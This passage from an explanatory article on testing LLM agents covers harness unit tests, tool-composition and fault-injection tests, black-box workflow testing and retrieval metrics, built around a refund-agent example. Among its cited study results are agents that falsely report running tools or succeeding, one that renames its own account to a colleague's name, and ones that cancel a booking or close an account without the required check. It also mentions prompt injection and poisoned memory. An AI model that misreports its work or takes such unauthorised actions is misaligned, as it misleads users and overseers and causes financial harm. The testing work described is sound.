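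*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends a similar combination of fixed model output, recorded traces and automatic checks. Its evaluation is qualitative, so it does not show how many faults such tests find.

### Malformed output, missing fields and failing tools

A harness also has to handle wrong or incomplete output. The table lists cases from Chen and colleagues' reports and what a unit test could require in each.

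| Model output | What the released software did | What a unit test could require |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation instead of the marked fields the parser looks for | LangChain stopped with an exception | No tool runs, and the model gets a request to correct the format |
| A tool call without a required argument | CrewAI passed an empty value to the tool and showed the user a raw Python error | The harness rejects the call and names the missing argument |
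| A commit message containing backticks | Gemini-CLI passed it to the shell, which treated the marked text as a command and dropped it | The message arrives unchanged |
| An empty reply | Gemini-CLI dropped the user's latest prompt and carried on | The prompt stays in the context, and the harness retries or reports an error |
| An edit to text that is not in the file, repeated after each error | Gemini-CLI let the attempts continue up to the step limit | The harness stops after a set number of equivalent failures |

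To write a test, developers must decide what the harness should do, and the four projects had decided differently. When a model gave a tool argument in a form the harness could not handle, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reports, and CrewAI displayed an error in 5 of 7. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model, and in 13 of its 29 reports the model kept retrying without success.

For the refund agent, a fixed call to `issue_refund` without an amount should make no payment and return an error that names the missing field. Permission rules are just as easy to test. If the limit is $100, one test can request $100.01 and require a refusal, and another can request $100 and require approval. If the harness enforces the eligibility check, a fixed message that calls `issue_refund` directly can test it. Otherwise, there is no rule to unit test, and only the model's behaviour prevents an unchecked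 refund.

Testing how a harness handles timeouts requires a simulated tool that keeps state. If a refund goes through but the confirmation arrives too late, a harness that tries again can refund the customer twice. To catch this, the simulated tool should record the refund before it raises the timeout error, and the test should count the refunds at the end. If the tool raised the error before recording the refund, the test would count only the refund from the retry, and the faulty harness would pass.

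A test of a single tool replaces the service behind it with a stand-in. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample set of tests for a web search tool. For a normal query, the tool has to send the right parameters to the search service and return the result. It also has to raise an error if the query is empty, produce a readable message if the connection is lost, and retry if it hits a rate limit. A similar set for `lookup_order` would include tests with an unknown order number and an order with several items.

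### Testing the model's choice on one request

Tests with fixed model output cannot show whether the model would produce that output. To check this, a tester sends the live model the agent's real instructions, its tool descriptions and a prepared context, then reads the model's tool call without executing it. For the refund agent, the context could contain a verified customer, an order for a broken kettle and the policy on damaged goods. The model should then call `check_eligibility` with that order's number, and a rule can check the tool's name and arguments. If several next steps are reasonable, the rule should accept all of them.

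If deterministic code handles a fixed message correctly once, it will do so every time, provided the test also controls outside influences such as the clock. One pass is therefore enough for that message, though it is no evidence about other messages. A model can make a correct tool call in one run and a wrong one in the next, so tests of the model's calls need repeated trials.

The team therefore needs a pass mark. If the model makes the right call with probability p and the trials are independent, the probability of at least m correct calls in n trials is

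P = Σₖ₌ₘⁿ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose p is 98%. A test that requires 50 correct calls out of 50 would fail 64% of the time even though nothing had changed. With a pass mark of 46 out of 50, it would fail only 0.3% of the time and would still detect a drop to 80% accuracy 98% of the time. It would miss a drop to 90% accuracy 43% of the time, so detecting smaller drops reliably takes more trials. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that general test frameworks such as pytest have no built-in support for requirements of this kind, so teams have to add the repeated trials and counting themselves.

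These tests need repeating whenever the instructions, the tool descriptions or the model change. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a home assistant that turns on the lights when someone says it is too dark to read. After an unannounced update to the model, the assistant sometimes asks instead whether the user would like a lamp on. A test that replays the model's old recorded output would keep passing, because the recording still contains the call that turns on the lights.

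### What open-source projects test

Developers write far more tests for ordinary code than for the model's choices. Hasan and colleagues classified samples of 377 test functions from 39 agent frameworks and 382 from 439 applications. Over 70% of the testing effort went to tools and workflows, less than 5% to the part in which the model plans, and around 1% to prompts. They call the lack of prompt tests a blind spot. But they counted only functions in files that follow the usual naming convention for Python tests, so their figures leave out evaluation scripts kept elsewhere.

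Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, searched more widely, through the code, documentation and configuration of 157 open-source agents. They found conventional tests in 137 projects and tests of security or safety limits in 95. For example, Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests to check that it cannot open a prohibited site, even when the web address contains login text. They found evaluations, benchmarks or red-team exercises in 78 projects, but adversarial tests in only 8. Such tests include prompt injection, in which untrusted content includes instructions meant to redirect the agent. These counts show that the files exist but don't measure the quality of the tests.

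Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how thoroughly the existing tests of ten widely used agents exercise the agents' harnesses, concentrating on harness code that depends on the model's output. To find this code, their analysis program starts from every statement that calls a model and follows the returned value through assignments, function calls and data structures. It marks each statement that uses the value or runs only if a condition on the value holds. In the refund agent, it would mark the parser and the permission check on refunds, but not the code that loads passwords at startup. The marked code made up, on average, 22% of an agent's lines and 32% of its branches.

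To get the mutation score, Xiong and colleagues planted faults in this code with standard tools. The table shows the averages for all ten agents and the results for five of them.

| Agent | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code (coding) | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code (coding) | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw (general purpose) | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
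| GPT Researcher (research) | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent (data science) | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| *Average of all ten* | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

The tests never executed 38% of the planted faults and executed another 26% without failing, so higher coverage alone would not expose all of the faults.

Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 conditions at which this code branches. Existing tests tried every outcome for 26% of these conditions and did not run half of them at all. Tests fully covered 38% of the conditions that handle tool calls, but 18% of those for recovering from errors and 14% of those for coordinating the agent's work. Tool calls have explicit formats that a tester can work from, while testing error recovery often requires recreating the steps that led to the error.

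All ten projects use simulated models and tools extensively. Xiong and colleagues note that this agrees with *Tangent*, a 2026 study of testing practices in agent applications by Pan, Stennett and colleagues. Kimi Code stands out because its tests share helpers for building complete model replies, scripted sequences of replies, and local servers that imitate the provider. OpenClaw's developers assembled their simulated parts in a more ad hoc way, so tests that reach code deep in the harness have to set up many of them again. The comparison is only suggestive, since OpenClaw also has about five times as much code.

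### Generating harness tests automatically

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for uncovered code of this kind. They instruct the model to use realistic set-ups, so that a simulated reply has the fields the real provider would send and a test of a late step includes the history that leads to it. The model can also look up class and function definitions to find out which inputs are valid.

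The first evaluation of HarnessTester used 250 past bugs from the ten agents that the projects' own tests had missed. HarnessTester received the faulty function or class without the fix or the bug report. A bug counted as detected if a generated test failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one, and a manual review confirmed that the test had exposed the same bug. Even though it was given the location of each bug, HarnessTester detected only 43 of the 250. The best alternatives, CoverUp for Python and Qodo Cover for TypeScript, detected 2 between them. Without its support for realistic set-ups, HarnessTester detected 15, so that support accounts for most of its advantage.

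HarnessTester also found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, targeting 100 functions in each codebase. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time Xiong and colleagues submitted the paper. One was in the Browser Use code that replaces passwords and other secrets before the agent saves its history. The code handled text and dictionaries inside a list but left a list inside another list unchanged. The generated test put the invented secret `token-123` in a nested list within an otherwise valid action and saved the history, and the secret was still in the file.

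Current versions have no repaired copy to compare against, so Xiong and colleagues inspected every failure by hand to separate real bugs from bad tests. Other teams should expect to do the same. In the historical experiment, 7 of the 50 apparent detections were false positives. One of those tests left a required field out of a tool call and checked for a fallback that the software was never supposed to provide.

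### What passing unit tests leave open

A test that fixes the model's output can't detect a bad choice by the model, because the tester has made the choice. In one Codex report, the agent claimed to have started an application and inspected its network traffic, although it lacked the necessary tools and the log contained no such calls. The message was well formed, so the harness reported no error. Of the 255 bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, 108 were silent errors of this kind, with a plausible result and no warning. Of the 67 cases in which the model ignored an instruction, 54 were silent. Repeated single-call tests can expose some wrong choices, but many of these bugs are hard to reproduce because they depend on a long history or on the state of the user's files.

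Unit tests also miss mismatches between components, such as the one between cents and dollars, and inputs that nobody thought to write down. For example, LangChain's parser looked for marked fields and failed when a user connected a model that answered in ordinary sentences. Generated tests can supply some of the missing inputs, and saved outputs from live runs can supply others, especially outputs that the harness rejected or handled badly. A team can turn each saved output into a new fixed message and decide what the harness should have done with it.

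Tests that use simulated parts can also miss failures. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, point out that passing such a test is a guarantee only if the simulation matches the real implementation, and the two can diverge as the real code changes. If the shop's order service renamed the field `price` to `total`, a simulated `lookup_order` that still returned `price` would keep every test passing while the live agent failed. Hora and Robbes analysed over 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that coding agents added simulated parts in 36% of their commits to tests, compared with 26% for other commits. The difference gives reviewers a reason to check the extra simulations, though it doesn't show that they were wrong or unnecessary.

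The simulation may also be too simple from the start. In another Codex report, a shell command exceeded its time limit and the harness stopped the main process. A second process that the command had started stayed alive and kept the output channel open, so the harness waited indefinitely. A simulated command that only raises a timeout error has no second process, so the same harness would pass the test. Simulating the model's provider can also hide faults. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) lists unexpected or missing provider parameters among typical harness bugs, and a simulated provider that accepts every request will not reject those with wrong parameters.

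A team can check its simulations by periodically running the same tests against the real services, using a test account with invented orders and a payment provider in test mode. These runs should also include an unknown order, an expired login and a command that starts a second process before it times out.

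## Tests of tools and agents in combination

The unit tests for `lookup_order` and `issue_refund` can all pass even when the refund agent refunds 100 times the price. `lookup_order` returns prices in cents, so its test checks that the price of a $49.99 toaster is returned as 4999. `issue_refund` takes dollars, so its test checks that a request for 49.99 withdraws $49.99 from the account. If the model copies the number from the first call into the second, the shop refunds $4,999 for the toaster.

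A composition test can find this by running both real tools on one test database:

```python
def test_refund_returns_what_the_customer_paid():
    shop = TestShop()
    shop.sell("A18", item="toaster", price="49.99")

    order = shop.tools.lookup_order("A18")
    shop.tools.issue_refund("A18", amount=order["price"])

    assert shop.ledger.paid_out("A18") == shop.ledger.paid_in("A18")
```

The line that passes on `order["price"]` stands in for the model, so the test gives the same result every time. The expected amount comes from the ledger, which records money in and out in one unit. If the tester took it from `lookup_order` instead, the test would compare 4999 with 4999 and pass the faulty pair. If `lookup_order` returns every price in the currency's smallest unit, a test with an order for 4,999 yen would also miss the fault, because the yen has no smaller unit.

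Other parts of the agent can change the symptom. If the harness limits refunds to $100, it blocks the $4,999 refund and the toaster's owner gets nothing, which looks like a fault in the permission check. Refunds for items that cost up to a dollar still go through, so the buyer of a 99-cent fridge magnet receives $99.

### Seven errors that need more than one part

| Error | Example in the refund agent | What to check where the parts meet |
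|---|---|---|
| Mismatched unit or format | `lookup_order` writes 3 April as 03/04, and `check_eligibility` reads 4 March and refuses a valid return | Both sides agree on unit, currency and date format for a known value |
| Stale value carried forward | The agent reads the order, an employee refunds half of it, and the agent then refunds the full price | The order has not changed between the lookup and the payment |
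| Wrong order | The agent closes the ticket, and then the refund fails | Each call comes after the calls whose results it needs |
| Partial completion | The refund goes through but the reply does not, so the next conversation starts with an unpaid-looking ticket | Payment, ticket and message are all done, or a record shows which are missing |
| Two tools change the same record | `escalate` sets the ticket to "waiting for staff", and `reply` overwrites this with "resolved" | The status after both calls, in either order |
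| Error message taken for data | `get_policy` returns "no results, service unavailable", and the agent says that no policy covers damaged goods | A failed call has an error status, and no later call uses its text as content |
| Context lost at a handoff | `escalate` sends a summary that omits an earlier partial refund | The summary contains every fact the recipient needs to act |

Tests for errors in the order of tool calls can easily be too strict. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes these errors as a wrong dependency graph, meaning the agent misjudges which calls need the results of others. A test should enforce only the order that those dependencies require. When handling a refund, for example, the agent may read the policy before or after it looks up the customer, but it can't know the refundable amount before it has seen the order.

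Agents that work together can also interfere with each other through what they share. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user of the AutoGen framework whose agent called tools registered for another agent because the two shared a group context. Testing either agent alone would not show this. Vinay adds the case where shared memory disappears or one agent overwrites it mid-task.

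*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which every tool worked but the agent messaged the wrong person. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. The rename and the message both went through, but a check that the recipient was the person named in the task would have caught the error when the agent sent the message.

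### Why long runs depart from the simple arithmetic

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, the chance that every step succeeds is 87% for seven steps and 67% for twenty. This formula is a useful baseline, but agents often violate its assumptions.

The exact rule for a chain of steps needs no independence:

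P(all n steps right) = ∏ᵢ P(step i right | all earlier steps right)

The simple formula uses the same success probability, p, for every step. That p usually comes from tests of single steps, and a step may be harder when nineteen others are already in the context. The formula also gives the probability of a run without errors, which equals the probability of success only if the agent never repairs a mistake.

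Agents recover from many errors without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate websites and desktop programs, and the agents recovered from 725 of them. The recovery rate ranged from 33% to 66% across the four combinations of model and benchmark. An agent counted as recovering if it resolved that particular error, even if it failed the task.

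A separate check after each step can also raise the success rate, or lower it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the resulting probability per step as

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

where c is the share of errors that the check flags, r the share of flagged errors that the agent then repairs, f the share of correct steps that the check flags by mistake, and b the share of those false alarms that lead the agent to damage a correct step. Take p = 98%, c and r both 80%, and f = 5%. If one false alarm in ten does damage, success over twenty steps rises from 67% to 78%. If four in ten do, it falls to 58%, even though the check still catches most errors.

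An early error can make later ones more likely. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) scored the same calls when the model was given a history of only correct earlier calls and when it was given its own history. On tasks with six dependent calls, the small model Llama 3.1 8B made 57% of the calls correctly with the correct history and 18% with its own.

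Much of that gap comes from the scoring. Each call had to match a fixed reference, and a model that held a wrong value had no way to work out the right ones, so none of the 869 calls made after an error counted as correct. Noorain and colleagues therefore rescored the saved outputs, accepting any call that continued correctly from the value the model held. On this measure, an earlier error made a correct call 15% less likely for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% less likely for another small model, with wide uncertainty on both figures. The three larger models made few errors, and one made none in 298 calls. Testing whether an agent can recover from an error requires the second scoring method, because the first cannot count a recovery as correct.

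*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) looks for the same effect in more realistic tasks. In a manual analysis, roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated housework) resembled it, but whether a step is correct in these tasks is a matter of judgement.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would imply, and concludes that errors at different steps are positively correlated. But positive correlation alone would make reliability fall more slowly. If every run got either all its steps right or all of them wrong, a task of twenty steps, each with a 98% success rate, would succeed 98% of the time. A faster fall means that the success rate per step declines during the run.

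The errors that cause a run to fail tend to come early. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang and colleagues placed the first decisive error at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, the figures don't show how often agents catch such errors in time. They still support putting checks at the first few handovers instead of only at the end.

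### Good results on parts, poor results on the whole

Scores on single tool calls are weak predictors of performance on chains of calls. According to Albayaydh and colleagues' summary of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, leading models choose calls well on single-turn tasks but do substantially worse when they have to track state over several turns.

*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DepthBench, a benchmark that reports results by the number of dependent calls. It has 163 working tools and 1,710 queries that need between zero and six calls. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 answered 90% of one-call queries, 95% of five-call queries and 60% of six-call queries. If each call had succeeded independently 90% of the time, GPT-5 would have answered only 59% of the five-call queries. It did much better than that, but its accuracy dropped suddenly at six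 calls. Only the six-call queries combine calls that use several earlier results with results that feed several later calls. The way calls depend on one another can therefore matter as much as the number of calls, and a test plan should include branches as well as straight sequences.

Results on the same benchmark show that a single-call test may miss a large difference between models. Kulkarni and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, with different reward schemes. With a scheme that rewarded only correct format and a correct final answer, the model solved 94% of one-call queries and 1% of two-call queries. With their own scheme, which also rewarded valid arguments and successful execution, it solved 99% of one-call queries and 98% of two-call queries.

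Tasks with less orderly requests are harder. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), the best result on tasks that need several tools was 43.75%. When some calls had to run in sequence and others in parallel, the best result was 25%. The comparison used models of the Claude Sonnet 4 generation.

Working pieces of code can fail in the same way when they are combined. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) let agents save successful sequences of tool calls as small programs, called skills, and reuse them across 126 tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 90% of the tasks with these simple skills, but only 79% when skills could also call other skills (nested skills). Yet the share of runs without an error was often 95–99% for nested skills, compared with 84% for GPT-5.2's simple ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96% of the tasks either way, but used over 50% more tokens with nested skills.

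A skill can run without error and still return output that makes another skill fail. In one case, a low-level skill fetched dog breed profiles but left some fields empty for rare breeds. A second skill crashed when it tried to split an empty temperament field into words, which caused a third skill, which was compiling an encyclopedia of breeds, to fail too. Before saving a skill, the system rejected it if more than half of its output fields were empty, unknown or zero, so a profile with one or two gaps could pass. A composition test of all three skills would have exposed the fault only if it included a breed with an empty temperament field.

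Research agents can fail to combine facts correctly even after finding all of them. *WebAggregator* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 159 questions whose answers require calculation, filtering or comparison across several web sources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 28% of them correctly. In 38 runs it visited every reference page and obtained the necessary facts, but it still answered only 42% of those questions correctly. GPT-4.1 answered 33% correctly in 30 such runs. The samples are small and the models are old, but the errors are familiar. Agents made unsupported assumptions about correct evidence, rounded intermediate results too early so that the error grew, and failed to revise mistaken reasoning. To detect the rounding error in a refund on three items with a 15% restocking fee, a test would compare the agent's final amount with one calculated from unrounded values.

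### Choosing pairs and chains

Seven tools make 42 ordered pairs and 210 ordered triples of distinct tools, plus 7 pairs in which a tool follows itself. Each combination needs 29 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one run out of ten, so the 42 pairs would take 1,218 runs and the 210 triples 6,090. A team can narrow the list because most of these combinations would test nothing useful. For example, `reply` followed by `get_customer` passes no information.

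1. Write down which tool's output feeds which tool's input. For the refund agent this gives eight pairs: `get_customer` to `lookup_order` (customer number); `lookup_order` to `get_policy` (type of product), to `check_eligibility` (order and date) and to `issue_refund` (price); `check_eligibility` to `issue_refund` (permission) and to `escalate` (reason); and `get_policy` and `issue_refund` to `reply` (terms and amount).
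2. Add everything that can go wrong around an irreversible action. Here that means `issue_refund` after a refusal, after an outdated lookup, and after another `issue_refund`.
3. Count combinations in live traces, and test the common ones more often. The count should follow values through the trace, because several other calls may separate `lookup_order` from the refund that uses its price.
4. Extend a pair to a chain of three where a value passes through an intermediate step, or where one result feeds several calls.
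5. For the chains that remain, choose the conditions by pairwise selection, a technique from combinatorial testing. It picks a small set of tests in which every pair of conditions occurs together at least once.

Suppose the payment method, the items, the currency and the behaviour of the refund tool can each take three values. Testing every combination takes 3⁴ = 81 tests. These nine contain every pair:

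| Payment | Items to refund | Currency | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The only item | Dollars | Works |
| Card | Both of two | Yen | Pays, then times out |
| Card | One of two | Kuwaiti dinars | Fails before paying |
| Voucher | The only item | Yen | Fails before paying |
| Voucher | Both of two | Kuwaiti dinars | Works |
| Voucher | One of two | Dollars | Pays, then times out |
| Card and voucher | The only item | Kuwaiti dinars | Pays, then times out |
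| Card and voucher | Both of two | Dollars | Fails before paying |
| Card and voucher | One of two | Yen | Works |

The list includes the dinar because it divides into 1,000 fils, which exposes code that always divides by 100. Pairwise selection can miss a failure that needs three particular conditions at once, so known dangerous combinations belong in the set even if it already covers all their pairs.

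*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) suggests how much testing hazards one at a time misses. Sixteen models attempted tasks with no hazard, with one hazard (such as a faulty tool or injected instructions), and with several at once. Of the failures in runs with several hazards, 18.9% occurred in none of the matching runs with a single hazard. Some of these failures may be due to chance variation between runs.

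The list also needs review when a tool's interface changes, even if its function stays the same. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compared nine models on 32 versions of their tool interfaces. Fully merging tools cut the success rate by a median of 19 percentage points, while splitting them made little difference. Designs that spread one operation over several calls were the hardest for most models. Some failures produced an explicit error, but others ended in a wrong action or value without an error.

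At each handover, a rule can compare the call's arguments with the results they came from. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) combines such a check with a check of the end state and a check that the values in the agent's report match those it received. In the toaster example, the first check would compare the price with the amount requested, the second the ledger with the amount owed, and the third the reply with the amount paid.

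### Making a tool fail halfway through

An agent that passes its tests when every tool works may still respond badly when a tool fails. A team can test for this by placing a wrapper between the harness and the real tools.

1. Run the task without a fault and confirm that it passes.
2. Restore the starting state and run it again. The wrapper forwards every call unchanged until it reaches the chosen one.
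3. At that call, introduce one fault. The wrapper can return an error without running the tool, run the tool and withhold the response, or return a response that looks normal but contains an empty, outdated or wrong value.
4. Let the live agent continue to the end, with the tools working normally again.
5. Compare the end state and the reply with the fault-free run, and count payments and repeated calls.
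6. Repeat with the fault at other calls. An error in `lookup_order` leaves the agent free to stop, while one after `issue_refund` leaves it with money already spent.

If a refund goes through but the response never arrives, the agent should look up the payment before it tries again. The test should fail if the agent pays twice, tells the customer that nothing was paid, or keeps retrying. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) lists endless retries as a possible result of timeouts and missing permissions. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, when a tool was faulty, the models mishandled the fault in about half of the runs. They falsely claimed success in 40% of the runs with the fault, compared with 27% of runs without a hazard.

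Restarting an agent from a saved checkpoint needs its own test. Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Conventional software guards against this by attaching the same key to every retry, so the payment service can recognise a duplicate. An agent's model writes the request anew each time, which may change a key derived from the wording but would not change one based on the order and the item. The test saves a checkpoint just before a refund, lets the refund go through, restores the checkpoint and counts the payments.

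### Finding the workflow from conversations

The methods described so far require access to the agent's tools, but a team that buys an agent from a supplier may have only its chat window. Lin, Yu and colleagues built AgentEval for this situation (*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, 2026). It looks for workflow boundaries, the points where an agent must obtain a confirmation, verify a prerequisite or validate an input before it continues. Because these boundaries separate stages of a conversation, AgentEval tests for ordering errors more directly than for mismatches between tools.

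AgentEval first explores the agent in 12 conversations of up to six turns each (16 of up to ten for a more complex banking agent). One language model sets a goal for each conversation and another plays the customer. In the early conversations, the simulated customer finds out what the agent offers, completes ordinary requests and repeats one of them to check that the answer is consistent. The later conversations are used to find behaviour that the earlier ones did not cover.

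A language model then labels each reply by what the agent was doing, such as "request confirmation". Replies that do the same thing get the same label, even if their wording differs. A simple algorithm draws a graph from the labels, with a node for each activity and an arrow from each activity to any that directly followed it. In an airline example, the agent looked up a booking, said it was eligible for cancellation, asked "Shall I go ahead?" and cancelled only after the customer agreed.

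AgentEval writes tests that disturb the workflow at each node. A test first replays the conversation that leads to the node, then changes one thing. For example, it sends "yes" before the agent has asked, or repeats a request for a cancellation the agent has just refused. A separate language model reads the conversation and returns pass, fail or inconclusive. AgentEval also writes functional tests, which repeat successful conversations and check that the agent still gives the same values.

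Lin and colleagues tried this on four customer-service agents, for an airline, a shop, a telecom company and a bank. With at most 50 boundary tests per agent, AgentEval covered 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries on average. It covered 2.0 to 7.0 fewer when it had only a summary of the graph in the prompt and no nodes as targets. The tests found real faults. The airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. The bank's agent closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was in transit, although its search had just returned the rule against doing so. The shop's agent charged $8.01 to exchange a kettle but reported $7.01.

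The reported false-alarm rates for boundary tests, 3–7%, are probably too low. They depend on another language model, which had access to the source code and classified failures as genuine or not. It classified 81 failed boundary tests as real faults, but a manual review confirmed only 43 of them.

Lin and colleagues planted bugs in copies of the agents to measure detection. They changed a rule in the prompt of 32 copies and made a tool return or write wrong data in 29 others. On average over five runs, AgentEval detected 28.0 of the 32 prompt bugs but only 17.0 of the 29 tool bugs. It did worst on the shop's agent, detecting 3.4 of 8 tool bugs. That agent often inferred the right value from the conversation and ignored the tool's wrong one, so the test passed. At other times it noticed that something was wrong and transferred the customer to a person, as its policy required, and the judge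 called the run inconclusive.

These figures leave out bugs that never show up in the conversation, such as a tool that silently changes the amount of a refund. Functional tests can also miss errors because they take their expected values from the exploratory conversations. If a price was wrong from the beginning, later runs are checked against that wrong price.

### When the agent works around a faulty tool

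The same recovery can happen with the toaster. If the customer writes "I paid $49.99" and `lookup_order` returns 4999, the model may recognise that the amount is in cents and refund the right amount. A system that tolerates a bad value is more robust than one that passes it on.

The fault is still there, and recovery depends on the model and on what the conversation contains. If the model converts correctly in 97% of cases, 30 out of 1,000 toaster refunds would go out at $4,999, a total loss of about $148,000. The success rate may also drop after a change of model or prompt, or when customers don't mention the price. A test that always mentions the price would overestimate how often the agent recovers.

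An agent that prefers the customer's figure to the tool's may also do so when the tool is right, for example when a customer who paid $49.99 claims to have paid $499. A pair of tests can distinguish good judgement from simple trust in the customer. In the first, the customer states the true price and the tool returns a wrong one. A safe agent would notice the conflict and check another source or escalate, since it can't know from the conversation alone which figure is right. In the second, the tool is right and the customer is wrong, and the agent should pay according to the record.

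The team therefore needs to assess the outcome and the tools separately. The scripted test copies the amount from `lookup_order` directly into `issue_refund`, so it fails whenever their units disagree. Runs with the live model then show how often the agent refunds the right amount anyway, and how often it reports the conflict. A grader should count a justified handover to a person as a correct response to a faulty tool, but the team should still file a bug report based on the log of tool results. Otherwise a better model could raise the pass rate while the defect remains for the next agent that uses the same tools.

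## Retrieval evaluations, and tests for poisoned context and memory

The refund agent bases its decisions partly on passages it fetches from the shop's policies and notes it fetches from its own memory. It can fail because the right passage never reaches the model, because the model doesn't use a passage it has, or because the fetched text is false. A retrieval evaluation detects missing passages. Detecting a false note usually takes a test that runs over several conversations, since the note may do no harm in the conversation that produced it.

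### Recall at k and nDCG

Retrieval produces a ranked list, and the harness copies the first k passages into the context. Recall at k is the share of the known relevant passages that are among those k:

Recall@k = (relevant passages in the top k) / (all relevant passages)

If the library has two passages on damaged goods and one of them is in the top five, recall at 5 is 0.5, whether that passage comes first or fifth.

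nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also rewards placing relevant passages first. Each passage has a relevance label relᵢ, here 1 or 0, and counts for less the further down it appears:

DCG@k = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible order)

A relevant passage contributes 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.39 at rank 5. The total is divided by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The order matters most if the harness may shorten the list, for example from five passages to two. If the model always reads all five, recall is the more direct measure.

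Both scores count passages, so three copies of the same rule count three times. When a question needs several facts, a tester can list them and mark which passages contain each one. Researchers call these facts nuggets. Subtopic recall is the share of them that appear in the top k passages. Suppose a refund depends on the deadline, the rule on damage and the rule on sale items. Five passages that all state only the deadline would have a subtopic recall of one third. Another score, α-nDCG, also takes rank into account and gives less credit for a fact that an earlier passage already supplied.

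### Labelling questions and passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with the help of retrieved passages. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes how a telecom company built a labelled set for a system that answers questions from business documents. The procedure below follows that example, with the fourth and sixth steps added.

1. Divide the documents into pages and give them to annotators in random order. The company had 479 documents and limited each page to 1,000 words.
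2. For each page, have the annotator write a question and its answer, and mark the exact words that contain the answer. Varied questions help. The company's 96 included yes-or-no questions, "how many" questions and questions about what happens under some condition.
3. Include questions that the library can't answer. There were 15 of these, and the correct response was to admit not knowing. Recall is undefined for them, so only the answer counts.
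4. Add questions from real customers. An annotator who has just read a page tends to reuse its wording, which makes the passage easier to find.
5. Run retrieval on a fixed copy of the library, save the passages that reach the model, and calculate recall or nDCG.
6. Grade the answers separately, once with the retrieved passages in the context and once with the marked passages supplied directly.

The unit of counting can change recall a great deal. Recall by word is the share of the marked words that retrieval returned. If `get_policy` returns the page on opened goods from the right policy document, but not the page on damaged goods, recall by document is 1 and recall by word is 0. Brabant compared both measures with two people's scores for the system's answers. Recall by word had a correlation of 0.35 with the human scores, and recall by document 0.05.

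These correlations come from a single system, which limits what they show. As Brabant points out, a measure of question difficulty alone would also correlate with answer quality, because easy questions get better answers. Such a measure could not distinguish between systems, because it would give them all the same score. Running at least two retrieval systems on the same questions avoids this problem.

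The two sets of answers from the last step help separate retrieval faults from other faults:

| Marked passage retrieved? | Answer from retrieved passages | Answer from marked passages | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Wrong | Right | Retrieval |
| Yes | Wrong | Right | The other passages in the context, or its length |
| Yes | Wrong | Wrong | The model's reasoning, its instructions, or the label |
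| No | Right | Right | An unmarked passage with the same fact, or the model's prior knowledge |

An agent can therefore score well on retrieval and still give wrong answers, like the research agents that visited every reference page but failed to combine the facts.

### How well retrieval scores predict answers

Scoring retrieval takes much less compute than running a whole agent, so it would be useful if the scores predicted the quality of the agent's answers. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Relevance* by connecting 15 retrieval systems to four report-writing pipelines, all using the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For 19 report topics, they measured the share of required facts that each report contained and supported with a suitable citation. The table shows how strongly this share correlated with two retrieval scores across the 15 systems.

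| Pipeline | How it searches | α-nDCG on required facts | nDCG on relevance labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | Once | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | With the original query and two generated ones | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Bullet List | With ten generated queries | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| LangGraph | Repeatedly, to fill gaps it has noticed | 0.29 | 0.23 |

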